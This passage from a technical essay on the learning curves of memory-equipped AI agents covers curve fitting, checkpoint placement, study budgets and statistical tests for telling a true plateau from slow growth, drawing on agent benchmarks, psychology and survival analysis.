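| 40 | 13% | 11% |
| 80 | 2% | 8% |

The agent is identical in both columns. With the heavy-tailed mix it does better at first, because the most common kind of task makes up 61 percent of its work. Later it does worse than it would if all kinds were equally likely, and it keeps meeting new kinds long after it would have seen them all in that case.

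Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects the environment. He adds that power curves can also arise in other ways, such as when many learners improve exponentially at different speeds, and that the resulting curves are practically indistinguishable. We therefore can't infer how a learner works from a power curve.

That second conclusion is more secure than the claim that the environment dominates. In the model, an agent either has mastered a kind of task or hasn't, so learners have few ways to differ. Novikov acknowledges that the model leaves out transfer between skills and generalisation, yet an agent's note that some prices in a database are in cents may help with dozens of kinds of question it hasn't met. Singh and colleagues' lineages played chess under the same rules against the same opponents, but some roughly doubled their scores while others declined. The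 environment can't account for those differences, although it may help explain why the successful lineages' gains slowed.

Novikov's argument gives evaluators a reason to choose work tasks carefully. In his example, four situations occur 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of the time. After five practice tasks drawn in those proportions, the learner can be expected to handle 82.9 percent of what it meets next, compared with 76.3 percent if the four situations are drawn equally often. After 20 tasks, equal proportions do better, at 99.7 percent compared with 97.6 percent. An agent could therefore improve more slowly at first and plateau earlier on a benchmark that balances its categories than it would in ordinary use.

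Forgetting lowers the level at which the curve flattens. Suppose that each time a kind of task comes up, the agent masters it with probability $w$ if it hasn't already, and loses the skill with probability $u$ if it has. In the long run the agent has mastered a share $w/(w+u)$ of the kinds. With $w = 0.6$ and $u = 0.2$, the curve levels off at 75 percent. The agent is still learning at that point, but it loses skills as fast as it gains them.

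### When one success makes the next easier

Novikov's model can also describe learning that builds on earlier learning. If the chance of mastering something new is proportional to the share $L$ already mastered, growth is proportional to $L(1 - L)$. The curve is S-shaped because growth is slow at the start, when the agent has little to build on, and at the end, when little remains to be learned.

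Zhu and colleagues explain the EdgeBench curves with the same product. They treat the score on a task as the sum of many small units, which the agent unlocks one by one. Unlocked units make others easier to unlock. In a software task, for example, the agent can only start debugging once it has a program that runs, and in a mathematical proof one lemma can shorten several later steps. The agent unlocks each remaining unit at a rate proportional to the help that unit receives from the unlocked ones. If that help is spread evenly across the task, the growth rate of the unlocked share $x$ is proportional to $x(1 - x)$.

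The logarithm comes from a separate argument about difficulty. Suppose that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching by a constant factor, while the agent's effort accumulates at a steady pace. The difficulty it has reached then grows with the logarithm of time. Putting the two parts together gives

$$\frac{dx}{d \ln t} = s\,x(1 - x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln\frac{x}{1-x} = s \ln\frac{t}{t_{\mathrm{mid}}},$$

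which is the log-sigmoid curve, written as a straight line in log-odds.

The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- Unlocked units stay unlocked.
- Help spreads evenly through the task. A bottleneck that holds up everything behind it can produce a long plateau or several S-curves in a row.
- No single unit carries much of the score, at least when averaged over the benchmark.
- The set of units that the agent can ever reach doesn't change during the run. If more hours open up new routes, the fitted ceiling isn't a true limit.
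- Different tasks reach their halfway points at about the same time and progress at similar speeds.

The last assumption is strong. Suppose the agent has finished half of the tasks and made no progress on the rest. The average $x$ is then 0.5, where the formula predicts the fastest growth, but no task is progressing. In general, variation in progress across tasks makes the average grow more slowly than $x(1-x)$ predicts. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an average over very different tasks may still be smooth and S-shaped without following their law, and they present the theory as one mechanism sufficient to produce the curve.

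The assumption that unlocked units stay unlocked suits a best-so-far score on a single long task, but not an agent whose notes can get worse. The theory is at most an analogy for held-out scores of agents with persistent memory.

### How well the EdgeBench curves fit

The log-sigmoid curve fits each of the five models' 12-hour average over all 134 tasks with an $R^2$ of at least 0.997 (mean 0.998). Zhu and colleagues compared it with three other S-shaped curves and a logarithmic curve with no ceiling, using averaged runs of 12, 28 and 72 hours. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a typical distance between curve and data, on the 100-point scale.

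| Curve | Error (points) | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 | Unlocked parts of a task help unlock the rest |
| Log-probit | 0.398 | The agent works through parts whose difficulty is log-normally distributed |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 | Growth whose driving force fades as progress accumulates |
| Weibull | 0.404 | Repeated attempts, with no benefit from earlier progress |
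| Log-linear | 0.717 | The same gain from every doubling of time, without limit |

The four S-shaped curves differ by 0.014 points, which is far too little to identify a mechanism. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that statisticians have known since the 1940s that the logistic and probit shapes are hard to tell apart. They prefer the log-sigmoid because of its explanation, citing their finding that one continuous run beats six fresh restarts, which counts against pure repeated attempts. But that finding is also consistent with the log-probit explanation, because an agent working steadily from easy parts to hard ones would also get further if it kept its work. The fits therefore don't establish whether the S-shape comes from successes that build on one another or from a wide range of difficulties.

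The log-linear curve has almost twice the error of the others, which is evidence that the gain per doubling changes over a run, though it also has two parameters to their three. Its error is still only about 0.7 points. If an error of 0.390 corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.998, an error of 0.717 corresponds to about 0.993, which many readers would also take as proof of a law.

### An average curve that no lineage follows

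Individual EdgeBench runs look different from the averages. Some climb gradually, and others plateau for a long time and then jump. The error of the log-sigmoid fit falls steadily as Zhu and colleagues average over more tasks, from one to all 134. They describe the log-sigmoid law as a property of the whole collection that may not be visible in any one task.

Psychologists faced the same problem when they averaged over people and animals. In 1956 William Estes warned that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same average curve. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* repeats this point for experiments in which people learn to sort objects by a rule. Each participant may discover the rule suddenly but at a different moment, so the average rises smoothly as the share of people who know the rule grows. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning experiments in neuroscience, finds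 that averaging over animals has hidden how abruptly many of them go from novice to expert.

Averaging can also produce a curve that follows a different formula from the individual curves. For decades many psychologists believed that reaction times fall along a power curve with practice. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in 2000 that an exponential describes individual people better, and that the power curve came largely from averaging over people who learn at different speeds. Fast learners produce the early gains in the average, and slow learners keep it improving later. Anderson (1999), reviewing the dispute, also reports the objection that most researchers had fitted power curves without a term for the level at which performance settles, and that the exponential might fit better once they included it.

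The surgical study *Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both?* gives a small example of group curves differing in shape from individual ones. Trainees practised a knot for keyhole surgery through 69 repetitions. A single exponential fitted most individual curves better, but a two-phase exponential, with a fast and a slow component, fitted the curves for the three groups.

The hyperbola fitted to the invented data, $20 + 45n/(n+20)$, could be the average of very different populations of lineages:

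| What each lineage does | Spread of true scores after 20 tasks (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| All lineages follow the hyperbola | 0 points |
| Each rises exponentially to 65 percent at its own rate | 13 points |
| Each jumps once from 20 to 65 percent | 23 points |

The exponential lineages average to this curve only if their rates $1/\tau$ follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/20 per task. The jumping lineages average to it only if the share that has jumped by task $n$ is $n/(n + 20)$, which is a third after 10 tasks and four-fifths after 80. The jumping lineages' average true score after 20 tasks is 42 percent, although none of them ever has that score.

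The average scores can't distinguish these cases, but the spread between lineages can help. With 50 test tasks per lineage, chance alone gives lineage scores a standard deviation of about 7 points. Four lineages would often be enough to reveal the jumps, since their scores would cluster near 20 and 65 percent, but probably too few to distinguish identical lineages from ones that rise at different rates.

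### Fitting a curve to each lineage

A nonlinear mixed-effects model avoids averaging before fitting. It gives every lineage its own curve by putting random effects on the curve's parameters. For exponential growth, the expected score of lineage $j$ could be

$$S_j(n) = S_0 + A\,(1 - e^{-n/\tau_j}), \qquad \ln \tau_j = \mu + b_j, \qquad b_j \sim \mathrm{Normal}(0, \sigma^2).$$

All lineages share $S_0$. Using the logarithm of $\tau_j$ keeps $\tau_j$ positive. The parameter $\mu$ describes the typical lineage, and $\sigma$ measures how much the lineages' speeds differ. The model can also let $A$ vary and keep the random effect for tasks.

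As in the logistic model, the typical lineage's curve differs from the average curve. The evaluator gets the average curve by simulating many lineages and averaging their scores. Suppose half the lineages have $\tau = 6$ and half have $\tau = 60$. The typical lineage, with $\ln\tau$ halfway between the two groups' values, has a $\tau$ of about 19 and completes almost 99 percent of its rise after 80 tasks. The average curve completes only 87 percent by then, because the slow half is still climbing.

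This approach is a compromise between fitting every lineage separately, which is noisy, and fitting the average, which can have the wrong shape. Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, examined the trade-off between these two risks in estimating a model's parameters. Evans, Brown and colleagues, in *Refining the Law of Practice*, used a Bayesian model of this kind to revisit the old dispute about practice, taking into account that more flexible formulas fit almost anything better. In most of the experimental settings they examined, the data favoured a delayed exponential, in which improvement begins slowly before the usual diminishing gains.

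A delayed start is plausible for agents too. An agent may spend a while collecting notes of little use and then combine them into a working tool. The three curves fitted to the invented data cannot represent this because each rises fastest at the beginning, but a log-sigmoid with $s$ above 1 can.

The main difficulty is that five checkpoints give little information about any single lineage. If a lineage is still improving at the last checkpoint, a fast rise to a low ceiling and a slow rise to a high one may fit it equally well. The estimates of its rate and ceiling then depend on the other lineages, or on the prior in a Bayesian analysis. It is usually sensible to let only one parameter, such as $\tau$, vary across lineages at first, and to add a second if one is clearly not enough.

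The model also forces every lineage's curve to follow its formula. If one lineage jumped from 20 to 65 percent between two checkpoints, an exponential model will represent the jump as fast, smooth learning. Plotting each lineage's raw scores over its fitted curve is a simple way to catch this, and four lineages need only four plots.

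## How many checkpoints to take and where to place them

The invented lineages had checkpoints at 0, 10, 20, 40 and 80 tasks, and an exponential, a hyperbola and a logarithm all fit the five scores closely. Better-placed checkpoints can distinguish these curves, and they also make the estimates for any one curve more precise.

A checkpoint helps to estimate a parameter only if changing that parameter would change the expected score there. In the hyperbola $S_0 + An/(n+h)$, the starting score $S_0$ is easiest to measure before the agent has learned anything. The total rise $A$ affects the score most late in the run, so the longest feasible run gives the most information about it. The number of tasks needed for half the rise, $h$, affects the score most when $n$ is close to $h$.

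### The best three checkpoints for a hyperbola

Pharmacologists have the same problem when they choose doses for a trial, and they call the hyperbola the Emax model. One common criterion, D-optimality, picks the design that makes the joint uncertainty about all the parameters as small as possible for a given number of observations. For the hyperbola, Flournoy, May and Tommasi (2018), in *The Effects of Adaptation on Maximum Likelihood Inference for Non-Linear Models*, put a third of the observations at zero, a third at the maximum $N$, and a third at

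$$x = \frac{N h}{N + 2h}.$$

With equal numbers of tests at 0, $x$ and $N$, the joint uncertainty is smallest when $x(N-x)/(x+h)^2$ is largest, which happens at the middle point given above. *Optimal designs for comparing curves* (2014) gives the same middle point for the related problem of comparing two groups' curves.

In the running example, $N$ is 80 and $h$ is 20, so the middle checkpoint should come after about 13 tasks. The expected score there is 38 percent, halfway between 20 percent at the start and 56 percent at the end. For every hyperbola, the best middle checkpoint is where the score is halfway between its first and last values. Lengthening the run moves this point slowly towards $h$, to 18 tasks for a run of 400.

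The evaluator doesn't know $h$ in advance, so the formula needs a guess. Flournoy and colleagues warn that a design built on one guess is usually not robust to another. But Dette, Kiss and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal designs for the emax, log-linear and exponential models*, found their designs for these particular curves relatively robust. The design in the running example also tolerates a wrong guess, as long as it isn't far off. Moving the middle checkpoint from 13 tasks to 20 reduces efficiency by about 4 percent, while moving it to 40 means the evaluator needs nearly 50 percent more tests for the same precision.

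The best middle checkpoint also depends on the formula. By the same method, it is at 17 tasks for the exponential fitted to the invented data and at 9 for the logarithm, so checkpoints at 10 and 20 cover all three formulas fairly well. Dette and colleagues add that the same three points are best for estimating the smallest dose that gives a chosen share of the effect, though the best division of observations among them differs. For an agent, that dose would be the number of tasks it needs to make, say, 90 percent of its gain during the run.

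Three checkpoints are also enough if the only goal is to estimate the parameters of these curves. *On the de la Garza Phenomenon* (2009) proves that for any design, however many points it has, some three-point design gives at least as much information about those parameters. Fewer than three points are too few to estimate the third parameter of the Emax or log-linear model, as *Saturated locally optimal designs under differentiable optimality criteria* (2014) notes.

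Both results assume the formula is correct, which three checkpoints can't test. An exponential, a hyperbola and a logarithm can each pass exactly through scores of 20, 38 and 56 percent at 0, 13 and 80 tasks. Checking the curve's shape takes more checkpoints. A log-sigmoid curve has four parameters, so five checkpoints leave only one to test its fit.

### A longer run or more checkpoints

Suppose the evaluator can add one checkpoint to the original five. The table gives the score that each fitted curve predicts at two candidate positions.

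| Extra checkpoint | Exponential | Hyperbola | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks | 53.8% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 160 tasks | 55.0% | 60.0% | 63.9% |

A checkpoint at 60 tasks is nearly useless for choosing between the curves. Detecting a one-point difference requires a standard error of half a point, which would take about 10,000 attempts. At 160 tasks the curves spread over 9 points, and 200 attempts could probably separate the exponential from the logarithm if the lineages were alike, but could not separate either one from the hyperbola. If the standard error allows for differences between lineages, even the 9-point gap might not be detectable. The gap would also shrink once the evaluator refitted the curves to include the new score.

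The checkpoint at 60 tasks also adds less work, since it requires only the tests, while the one at 160 doubles the work that every lineage has to do.

Taking many checkpoints doesn't make up for a short run. Singh and colleagues took 21 per lineage in their board games, but GPT-5.5 was still improving slowly when its runs ended, so they could not establish where it would level off.

Raudenbush and Liu worked out in 2001 how the duration of a study, the frequency of measurement and the number of participants affect its power to detect a difference in growth between two groups. The reasoning carries over to lineages. Suppose each of $J$ lineages improves along a straight line and the evaluator measures it $K$ times, at equal intervals over a duration $D$. The variance of the average growth rate is

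$$\frac{1}{J}\left[\sigma_b^2 + \frac{12\,\sigma^2 (K-1)}{D^2 K(K+1)}\right],$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the lineages' true growth rates and $\sigma^2$ is the error variance of one lineage's score at one checkpoint. Doubling the duration divides the second term by four. Going from 5 measurements to 10 lowers it by only 39 percent. Neither affects $\sigma_b^2$, which only more lineages can average out.

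A longer run helps less when agents gain a similar amount from each doubling of experience. If the model is a straight line in the logarithm of experience, moving the checkpoints from 0, 10, 20, 40 and 80 tasks to 0, 20, 40, 80 and 160 lowers the second term by about a quarter.

Timmons and Preacher simulated curved growth in 2015 and found that more measurements gave more precise estimates. For curves such as the exponential, concentrating measurements where the curve bends most usually worked best. For an agent that learns quickly at first, this is early in the run.

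### Equal spacing or doubling

Doubling schedules follow that advice because half of their checkpoints fall in the early part of the run. At the scale of the running example, they are only slightly more precise than evenly spaced checkpoints. If every score has a standard error of 3.5 points, checkpoints at 0, 10, 20, 40 and 80 tasks estimate the hyperbola's asymptote with a standard error of about 7.4 points, compared with 7.9 for checkpoints every 20 tasks. A doubling schedule that ends at 160 tasks lowers it to 5.0.

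The difference becomes large in longer runs. With five equally spaced checkpoints over 1,280 tasks, the second would come after 320, when the hyperbola has completed 94 percent of its rise, and the evaluator would learn almost nothing about $h$. Testing every 10 tasks would fix this but takes 129 checkpoints, while testing at 0, 10, 20, 40 and so on, doubling up to 1,280, takes nine.

Doubling leaves a long gap at the end. An agent could get worse after 700 tasks and recover by 1,200 without any checkpoint showing it. A sudden jump in that gap would also be hard to date. Adding one or two checkpoints inside the last interval, for example at 900 and 1,100 tasks, takes little work compared with running a lineage that far.

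### Schedules in recent agent studies

*Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) compared memory systems for personal assistants after three and nine weeks of simulated chat and email, and found that their ranking changed. Two checkpoints can show this change, but not when it happened or whether a system was levelling off. Counting the study's control without memory as a third point, at zero experience, would make it possible to fit a hyperbola but would leave no data to check the fit.

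| Study | Checkpoints | Independent repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Spencer | 2, after three and nine weeks | Six simulated users, with three repeats of the randomised steps |
| Wang and colleagues (MemGuard) | 5, after each fifth of the task stream | Five seeds, or two on the longest stream |
| Singh and colleagues (board games) | 21, one before each of 20 rounds and one at the end | One lineage per model and game setting |

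Wang and colleagues used five equally spaced checkpoints, so the first comes after a fifth of the stream, which is about 137 of the 684 WebArena tasks and about 459 of the 2,294 software issues. All the learning before that point is combined into a single average. If their agents learned as fast as the invented ones, most of their improvement would come before the first checkpoint. These checkpoints are better suited to testing whether the gap between two methods widens over a long stream, which was the researchers' question, than to fitting a growth curve.

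Singh and colleagues' dense schedule captured changes that five checkpoints would miss. At checkpoint 1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 used their saved tools and notes in fewer than 20 percent of the chess decisions where they were relevant. By checkpoint 3, they used them in 93 to 99 percent. To an evaluator who tested only every fifth round, the agents would have appeared to use their tools from the first update onwards.

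The drawback is that each checkpoint's score is noisy, because it comes from only 12 ordinary held-out games. Spreading the same 252 games over six checkpoints, for example 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, would give 42 games each and cut the standard error of a score near 50 percent from 14 points to 8. The noise matters less for a fitted curve, which uses all 252 games either way, than for claims about a particular checkpoint, such as when an agent performed best.

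None of the three schedules makes up for having few lineages. Spencer's six users measured at two horizons give better evidence that a result will recur than one lineage measured 21 times, but the 21 measurements describe that lineage far better.

### Dividing a fixed budget

If a test task costs as much as a work task, a study with $J$ lineages, a longest run of $N$ tasks, and $K$ checkpoints with $m$ tests per lineage costs

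$$J\,(N + Km)$$

tasks. The running example costs $4 \times (80 + 250) = 1{,}320$ tasks, and tests account for 1,000 of them. The best number of tests per lineage and checkpoint depends on how similar the attempts within a lineage are. With intraclass correlation $\rho$, the standard error of an average score is smallest at

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{N}{K}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.05$ this gives 17 tests, about a third of the 50 in the running example. The more the lineages differ, the fewer tests each one should get, so $\rho = 0.2$ gives 8 and $\rho = 0.01$ gives 40. A rough guess at $\rho$ is enough, because the variance changes little near the optimum. At $\rho = 0.05$, any number of tests from 10 to 30 keeps the variance within 8 percent of its minimum.

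Each design below uses 1,320 tasks. The standard errors are for a score of 50 percent with $\rho = 0.05$, and the margins use the $t$ correction for the number of lineages.

| Lineages | Longest run (tasks) | Checkpoints | Tests per lineage and checkpoint | Standard error | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 5 | 72 | 7.3 | 31 |
| 4 | 80 | 5 | 50 | 6.6 | 21 |
| 8 | 80 | 5 | 17 | 5.8 | 14 |
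| 12 | 80 | 3 | 10 | 5.5 | 12 |
| 6 | 160 | 6 | 10 | 7.8 | 20 |

Doubling the lineages from four to eight narrows the margin by a third at no extra cost. The design in the last row may be the better choice, because it doubles the horizon with about the same margin as the original design. The design in the fourth row is the most precise, but three checkpoints are too few to show that the formula is wrong.

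With ten tests, any one lineage's score would have a standard error of 16 points, so an evaluator who wants to know whether lineages improve gradually or in jumps needs more tests. The calculation also leaves out differences between tasks. Giving each lineage its own sample of tasks from a larger pool, and keeping that sample fixed across checkpoints, reduces the risk that one unrepresentative set skews the results for every lineage.

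Differences between lineages add nothing to the error at checkpoint 0, so extra tests there are fully effective at reducing it. At later checkpoints, adding tests at the same checkpoint doesn't average out the effect of a bad memory update, but testing at a neighbouring checkpoint can. If scores jump around from one checkpoint to the next by more than chance would explain, the evaluator should spread the same number of tests over more checkpoints.

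### Choosing checkpoints after the run

The best checkpoint schedule depends on the growth curve, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. Flournoy and colleagues study the usual solution, a two-stage design. The researcher estimates the curve's parameters roughly from a small first stage, uses those estimates to place the observations in the second stage, then fits the curve to the data from both stages.

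With agents, the second stage doesn't need new runs. The evaluator can save the memory every five tasks, which usually takes few resources, and decide later which copies to test. In the running example, the evaluator might first test the copies from 0 and 80 tasks and find scores of 20 and 56 percent. The best middle checkpoint for a hyperbola is where the score is about 38 percent. The copy from 20 tasks scores 42 percent, so it is too late, and the copy from 10 tasks scores 35 percent, so it is slightly too early. After testing four copies, the evaluator knows that the best middle checkpoint is between 10 and 20 tasks. This works only while the same model is available, so an evaluator who relies on a commercial provider shouldn't wait too long.

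Adaptive placement makes the error margins harder to calculate. Flournoy and colleagues prove that the estimates still approach the true values as the second stage grows. But when the first stage is small, the errors don't follow a single normal distribution, and the usual formula for their size is wrong. In their simulations with the hyperbola, the adaptive design sometimes beat one based on a fixed guess, depending on how the guess was wrong. An evaluator can get valid margins by simulating the whole procedure, including the choice of checkpoints, many times.

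Adapting the length of the run is riskier. Suppose every doubling of experience truly adds 6 points, and the evaluator plans to stop at the first doubling that adds less than 2. With 200 independent attempts per checkpoint, a measured gain has a standard error of about 5 points. About one gain in five will then fall below 2 points by chance, and the probability that this happens at least once over three doublings is more than half. The run then ends just after an unlucky score, and the curve appears to flatten because of the stopping rule. If the evaluator instead continues until the agent reaches a target, the final score is probably a lucky one.

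The evaluator should write down the stopping rule before the first test. A fixed length is the simplest rule. A rule based on cost, such as running until the budget is spent, is also harmless as long as spending doesn't depend on how well the agent is doing. If the rule has to use the scores, the evaluator needs to decide in advance how many times to check them and what threshold to use, and include both in the simulation.

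### Joining short runs into a long curve

Duration is an even worse problem in studies of human development, because following people from childhood to old age takes a lifetime. In 1953 Bell proposed the accelerated longitudinal design, in which researchers follow groups of different ages for a short time and join the overlapping pieces into one curve. McArdle, Ferrer-Caja and colleagues (2002), in *Comparative Longitudinal Structural Analyses of the Growth and Decline*, applied it to about 1,200 people who each took a set of ability tests on two occasions. Two occasions reveal little about the shape of one person's development, but the participants' ages covered most of the life span, and a mixed-effects growth model combined their scores into curves that rise and then fall.

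For agents, the equivalent of an older participant is a lineage that starts with a pre-filled memory. Three groups of lineages could each do 80 tasks at the same time:

| Group | Memory at the start | Stretch of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| A | Empty | 0 to 80 tasks |
| B | Notes equivalent to 60 tasks | 60 to 140 tasks |
| C | Notes equivalent to 120 tasks | 120 to 200 tasks |

The evaluator would cover 200 tasks in the time it takes to do 80, but it is hard to obtain notes equivalent to 60 or 120 tasks. Copying group A's memories after 60 tasks gives an exact match but saves no time, since group B has to wait for them. Merging the notes of several lineages that worked in parallel is faster but produces a different kind of memory, because two lineages with 60 tasks each probably learned many of the same things, and neither built on what the other had found.

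An operator with many deployed agents could use memories that are already months old. These memories may come from an earlier model or a different mix of work, and if the operator wiped the memories of agents that performed badly, only those of the successful agents remain. Developmental researchers face a similar problem when they compare people born in different decades, who differ in schooling and health as well as age.

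Simulated histories work best when the memory consists of facts about a user. In Spencer's study, software scripted the events of a fictional user's life and a language model wrote them up as chat and email, so nine weeks of history took less than nine weeks to produce. Such a history is less suitable for agents that learn skills, because much of what these agents store comes from their own mistakes.

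The evaluator can use the overlaps to test whether the pieces belong to one curve. If they do, groups A and B should have the same scores and improve at the same rate between 60 and 80 tasks. Comparing the rates takes at least two shared checkpoints. In the mixed-effects model, the evaluator can add a term for the group and another for the group's growth rate. If either term is clearly different from zero, the pieces don't belong to one curve and the evaluator shouldn't join them.

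A small study can miss such a mismatch. With four lineages per group and 50 tests each, the difference between two groups' scores has a standard error of about 9 points, so a true gap of 10 points would often look like chance. The overlap between groups B and C is even weaker evidence. Both started with memories that somebody else assembled, so their agreement doesn't show that a lineage with 120 tasks of its own experience would score the same.

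## Telling a plateau from slow growth

A plateau is a stretch over which further experience changes the score by less than a margin stated in advance. Suppose the four invented lineages score 56 percent at 80 tasks and 57 percent at 160. The curve looks flat on a plot, but the evidence is only a difference of two successes out of 200. On that basis, an operator might stop paying for further training, and a safety evaluator might conclude that a dangerous score won't rise much more.

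### When the last gain isn't significant

A significance test assumes that nothing changed and rejects that assumption only if the measured difference would be unlikely under it. A non-significant gain therefore means either that the agents barely improved or that the study was too small to detect the improvement.

In the running example, the second explanation is often right. Suppose the agents' true success rate rises from 56 to 60 percent between 80 and 160 tasks. With 200 attempts at each checkpoint, the measured gain has a standard error of 4.9 points, so it must reach almost 10 points to be significant at the 5 percent level. The table shows how often the test detects a true gain of a given size, and how many attempts it needs to detect that gain 80 percent of the time.

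| True gain from 56 percent | Detected with 200 attempts per checkpoint | Attempts per checkpoint for 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 13% | 2,400 |
| 6 points | 23% | 1,050 |
| 10 points | 54% | 370 |

The agents gained six points in the previous doubling, from 40 to 80 tasks. If they gained another six points in the next doubling, an evaluator who treats every non-significant gain as a plateau would still wrongly report one about three times out of four. This error becomes more common as the study gets smaller.

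These figures ignore differences between lineages. If the lineages' true gains have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of four lineages has a standard error of at least 2.5 points, however many test tasks they attempt. With the $t$ multiplier of 3.18 for four lineages, a gain below 8 points can't be significant.

### Testing for flatness with a margin

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the score is still changing by at least a margin $\delta$, rather than that it isn't changing. Let $\Delta$ be the true gain per doubling of experience. The evaluator tests two null hypotheses, $\Delta \ge \delta$ and $\Delta \le -\delta$, each at the 5 percent level, and may declare a plateau only after rejecting both. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for $\Delta$ lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

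The 90 percent interval for the difference between the scores of 56 and 57 percent runs from about −7 to 9 points. It includes both zero and the 6-point gain from the previous doubling, so the agents may have stopped improving or may be improving as fast as before. With a margin of 3 points, the evaluator can't declare a plateau, and couldn't even if the two scores were identical, because the interval would still be about ±8 points.

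Demonstrating a plateau means ruling out growth of a given size, which takes more data than detecting growth of that size. The table gives the number of attempts needed at each of two checkpoints for an 80 percent chance of passing the plateau test when the agents' true success rate is 56 percent at both.

| Margin per doubling | Attempts per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 420 |
| 5 points | 1,700 |
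| 3 points | 4,700 |
| 2 points | 10,600 |

Spreading the tests over several doublings reduces the number of attempts needed. With four checkpoints at 80, 160, 320 and 640 tasks, a straight line through the scores estimates the gain per doubling far more precisely, and 470 attempts at each checkpoint are enough for the 3-point margin. However, the run is eight times as long. The line also averages over the whole run, so it could miss a rise near the end that follows a flat beginning.

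The number of lineages also limits this test. If gains per doubling have a standard deviation of 5 points across lineages, a 90 percent interval from four lineages extends at least 5.9 points on either side of the estimate. A margin of 3 points requires at least ten lineages, and more for a good chance of success.

The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the scores, because a wide enough margin would contain any interval. The right size depends on the decision. An operator who plans to go from 80 to 400 tasks has 2.3 doublings ahead, so a margin of 3 points per doubling would allow up to 7 more points if the gain per doubling stays constant. Stating the margin per doubling also helps avoid mistaking small gains per task for a plateau. The logarithmic curve fitted to the invented data gains about 0.14 points per task at task 80 and 0.01 at task 1,000, but it gains 8 points with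 every doubling.

A flat average can also hide lineages that are still changing. If two lineages gain 10 points and two lose 10, the average stays the same. Novikov lists averaging over learners or skills as one source of apparent plateaus. Plotting each lineage separately is the simplest way to avoid being misled by the average.

### Curves with and without a ceiling

Another approach is to fit one curve that levels off and one that doesn't, and compare them. Test scores can't pass 100 percent, so the natural rival to a curve with a ceiling is one that keeps climbing towards 100, such as the logistic regression on the logarithm of experience. The Akaike information criterion scores each fit as

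$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L,$$

where $k$ is the number of fitted parameters and $L$ is the probability of the data under the fitted curve. Lower is better, and a difference of $d$ between two curves means that the data support the better one $e^{d/2}$ times as strongly.

On the five invented checkpoints, the hyperbola with its ceiling of 65 percent fits more closely than the logistic regression, but it has three parameters and the regression has two. After a penalty for the extra parameter, the data favor the regression by a factor of about two, which is very weak evidence. Someone who fitted only the hyperbola would have reported a ceiling without learning that the data don't require one.

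Cancer researchers make the same comparison with far better data. In some trials, a share of the patients never relapse, so the curve of relapse-free patients levels off above zero. Statisticians call a model with such a plateau a cure model. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) fits cure and non-cure models to data from 261 adults with acute myeloid leukaemia, followed for up to 7.3 years. The best cure model had an AIC of 588.8 and the best non-cure model 610.1, a relative likelihood of about 40,000 to 1 in favour of a plateau. Comparing the cure model only with the simplest non-cure model, an exponential with an AIC of 768.5, would have greatly exaggerated the evidence.

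A curve with a ceiling can also win while the score is still well below it.

### How high the ceiling might be

An evaluator who fits a curve with an asymptote should report an interval for the asymptote. To find it, the evaluator fixes the asymptote at one value after another, refits the rest of the curve each time, and keeps every value at which $\ln L$ is within 1.92 of its maximum. For the hyperbola and the invented data, this gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 54 to 88 percent, with a best estimate of 65 percent. Differences between lineages would widen the interval.

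The table shows the two curves at the ends of that interval.

| Experience (tasks) | Observed | Ceiling 54%, half the rise by task 10 | Ceiling 88%, half the rise by task 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| 10 | 35% | 37% | 32% |
| 20 | 42% | 43% | 39% |
| 40 | 50% | 48% | 49% |
| 80 | 56% | 50% | 60% |
| 160 | not tested | 52% | 70% |

A curve with a low ceiling and a fast rise can fit the same scores about as well as one with a high ceiling and a slow rise, and the two are harder to tell apart the earlier the run stops. In the hyperbola, the gain after $n$ tasks is $An/(n+h)$, where $A$ is the total rise and $h$ is the number of tasks needed for half of it. When $n$ is much smaller than $h$, the gain is close to $(A/h)\,n$, so we can estimate the ratio $A/h$ from the scores but not $A$ or $h$ separately.

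For example, suppose the evaluator had stopped after 10 tasks. The hyperbola with a ceiling of 65 percent predicts scores of 20, 29 and 35 percent after 0, 5 and 10 tasks. A hyperbola that has a ceiling of 100 percent and reaches half its rise at task 43 predicts 20, 28.3 and 35 percent. No realistic number of tests would distinguish these curves, although one agent would level off 35 points below the other.

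Medical evidence suggests this problem is common. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a comparison of six cancer trials, each analysed at two follow-up times. Cure models' early estimates of average survival sometimes differed meaningfully from the later ones, and the researchers couldn't predict in which direction.

### The test for sufficient follow-up

Survival analysts have formalized the plateau question. When the curve of relapse-free patients goes flat, they need to know whether the remaining patients are cured or will relapse after the study ends. Follow-up is sufficient if the study lasts longer than the latest time at which an uncured patient could relapse.

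Maller and Zhou proposed the first test of this condition in 1992. It compares the length of the flat stretch at the end of the study with how busy the period just before it was. In the leukaemia trial, the last death, relapse or treatment failure came on day 1,679 and the longest follow-up ended on day 2,659, so the final 980 days had no events. In the 980 days up to and including the last event, there were 19. The version of the test that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues use requires more than

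$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.75} - 1 \approx 9.4$$

events in that earlier window, so they concluded that follow-up was sufficient. If patients were still relapsing, such a long silence after 19 events would be unlikely.

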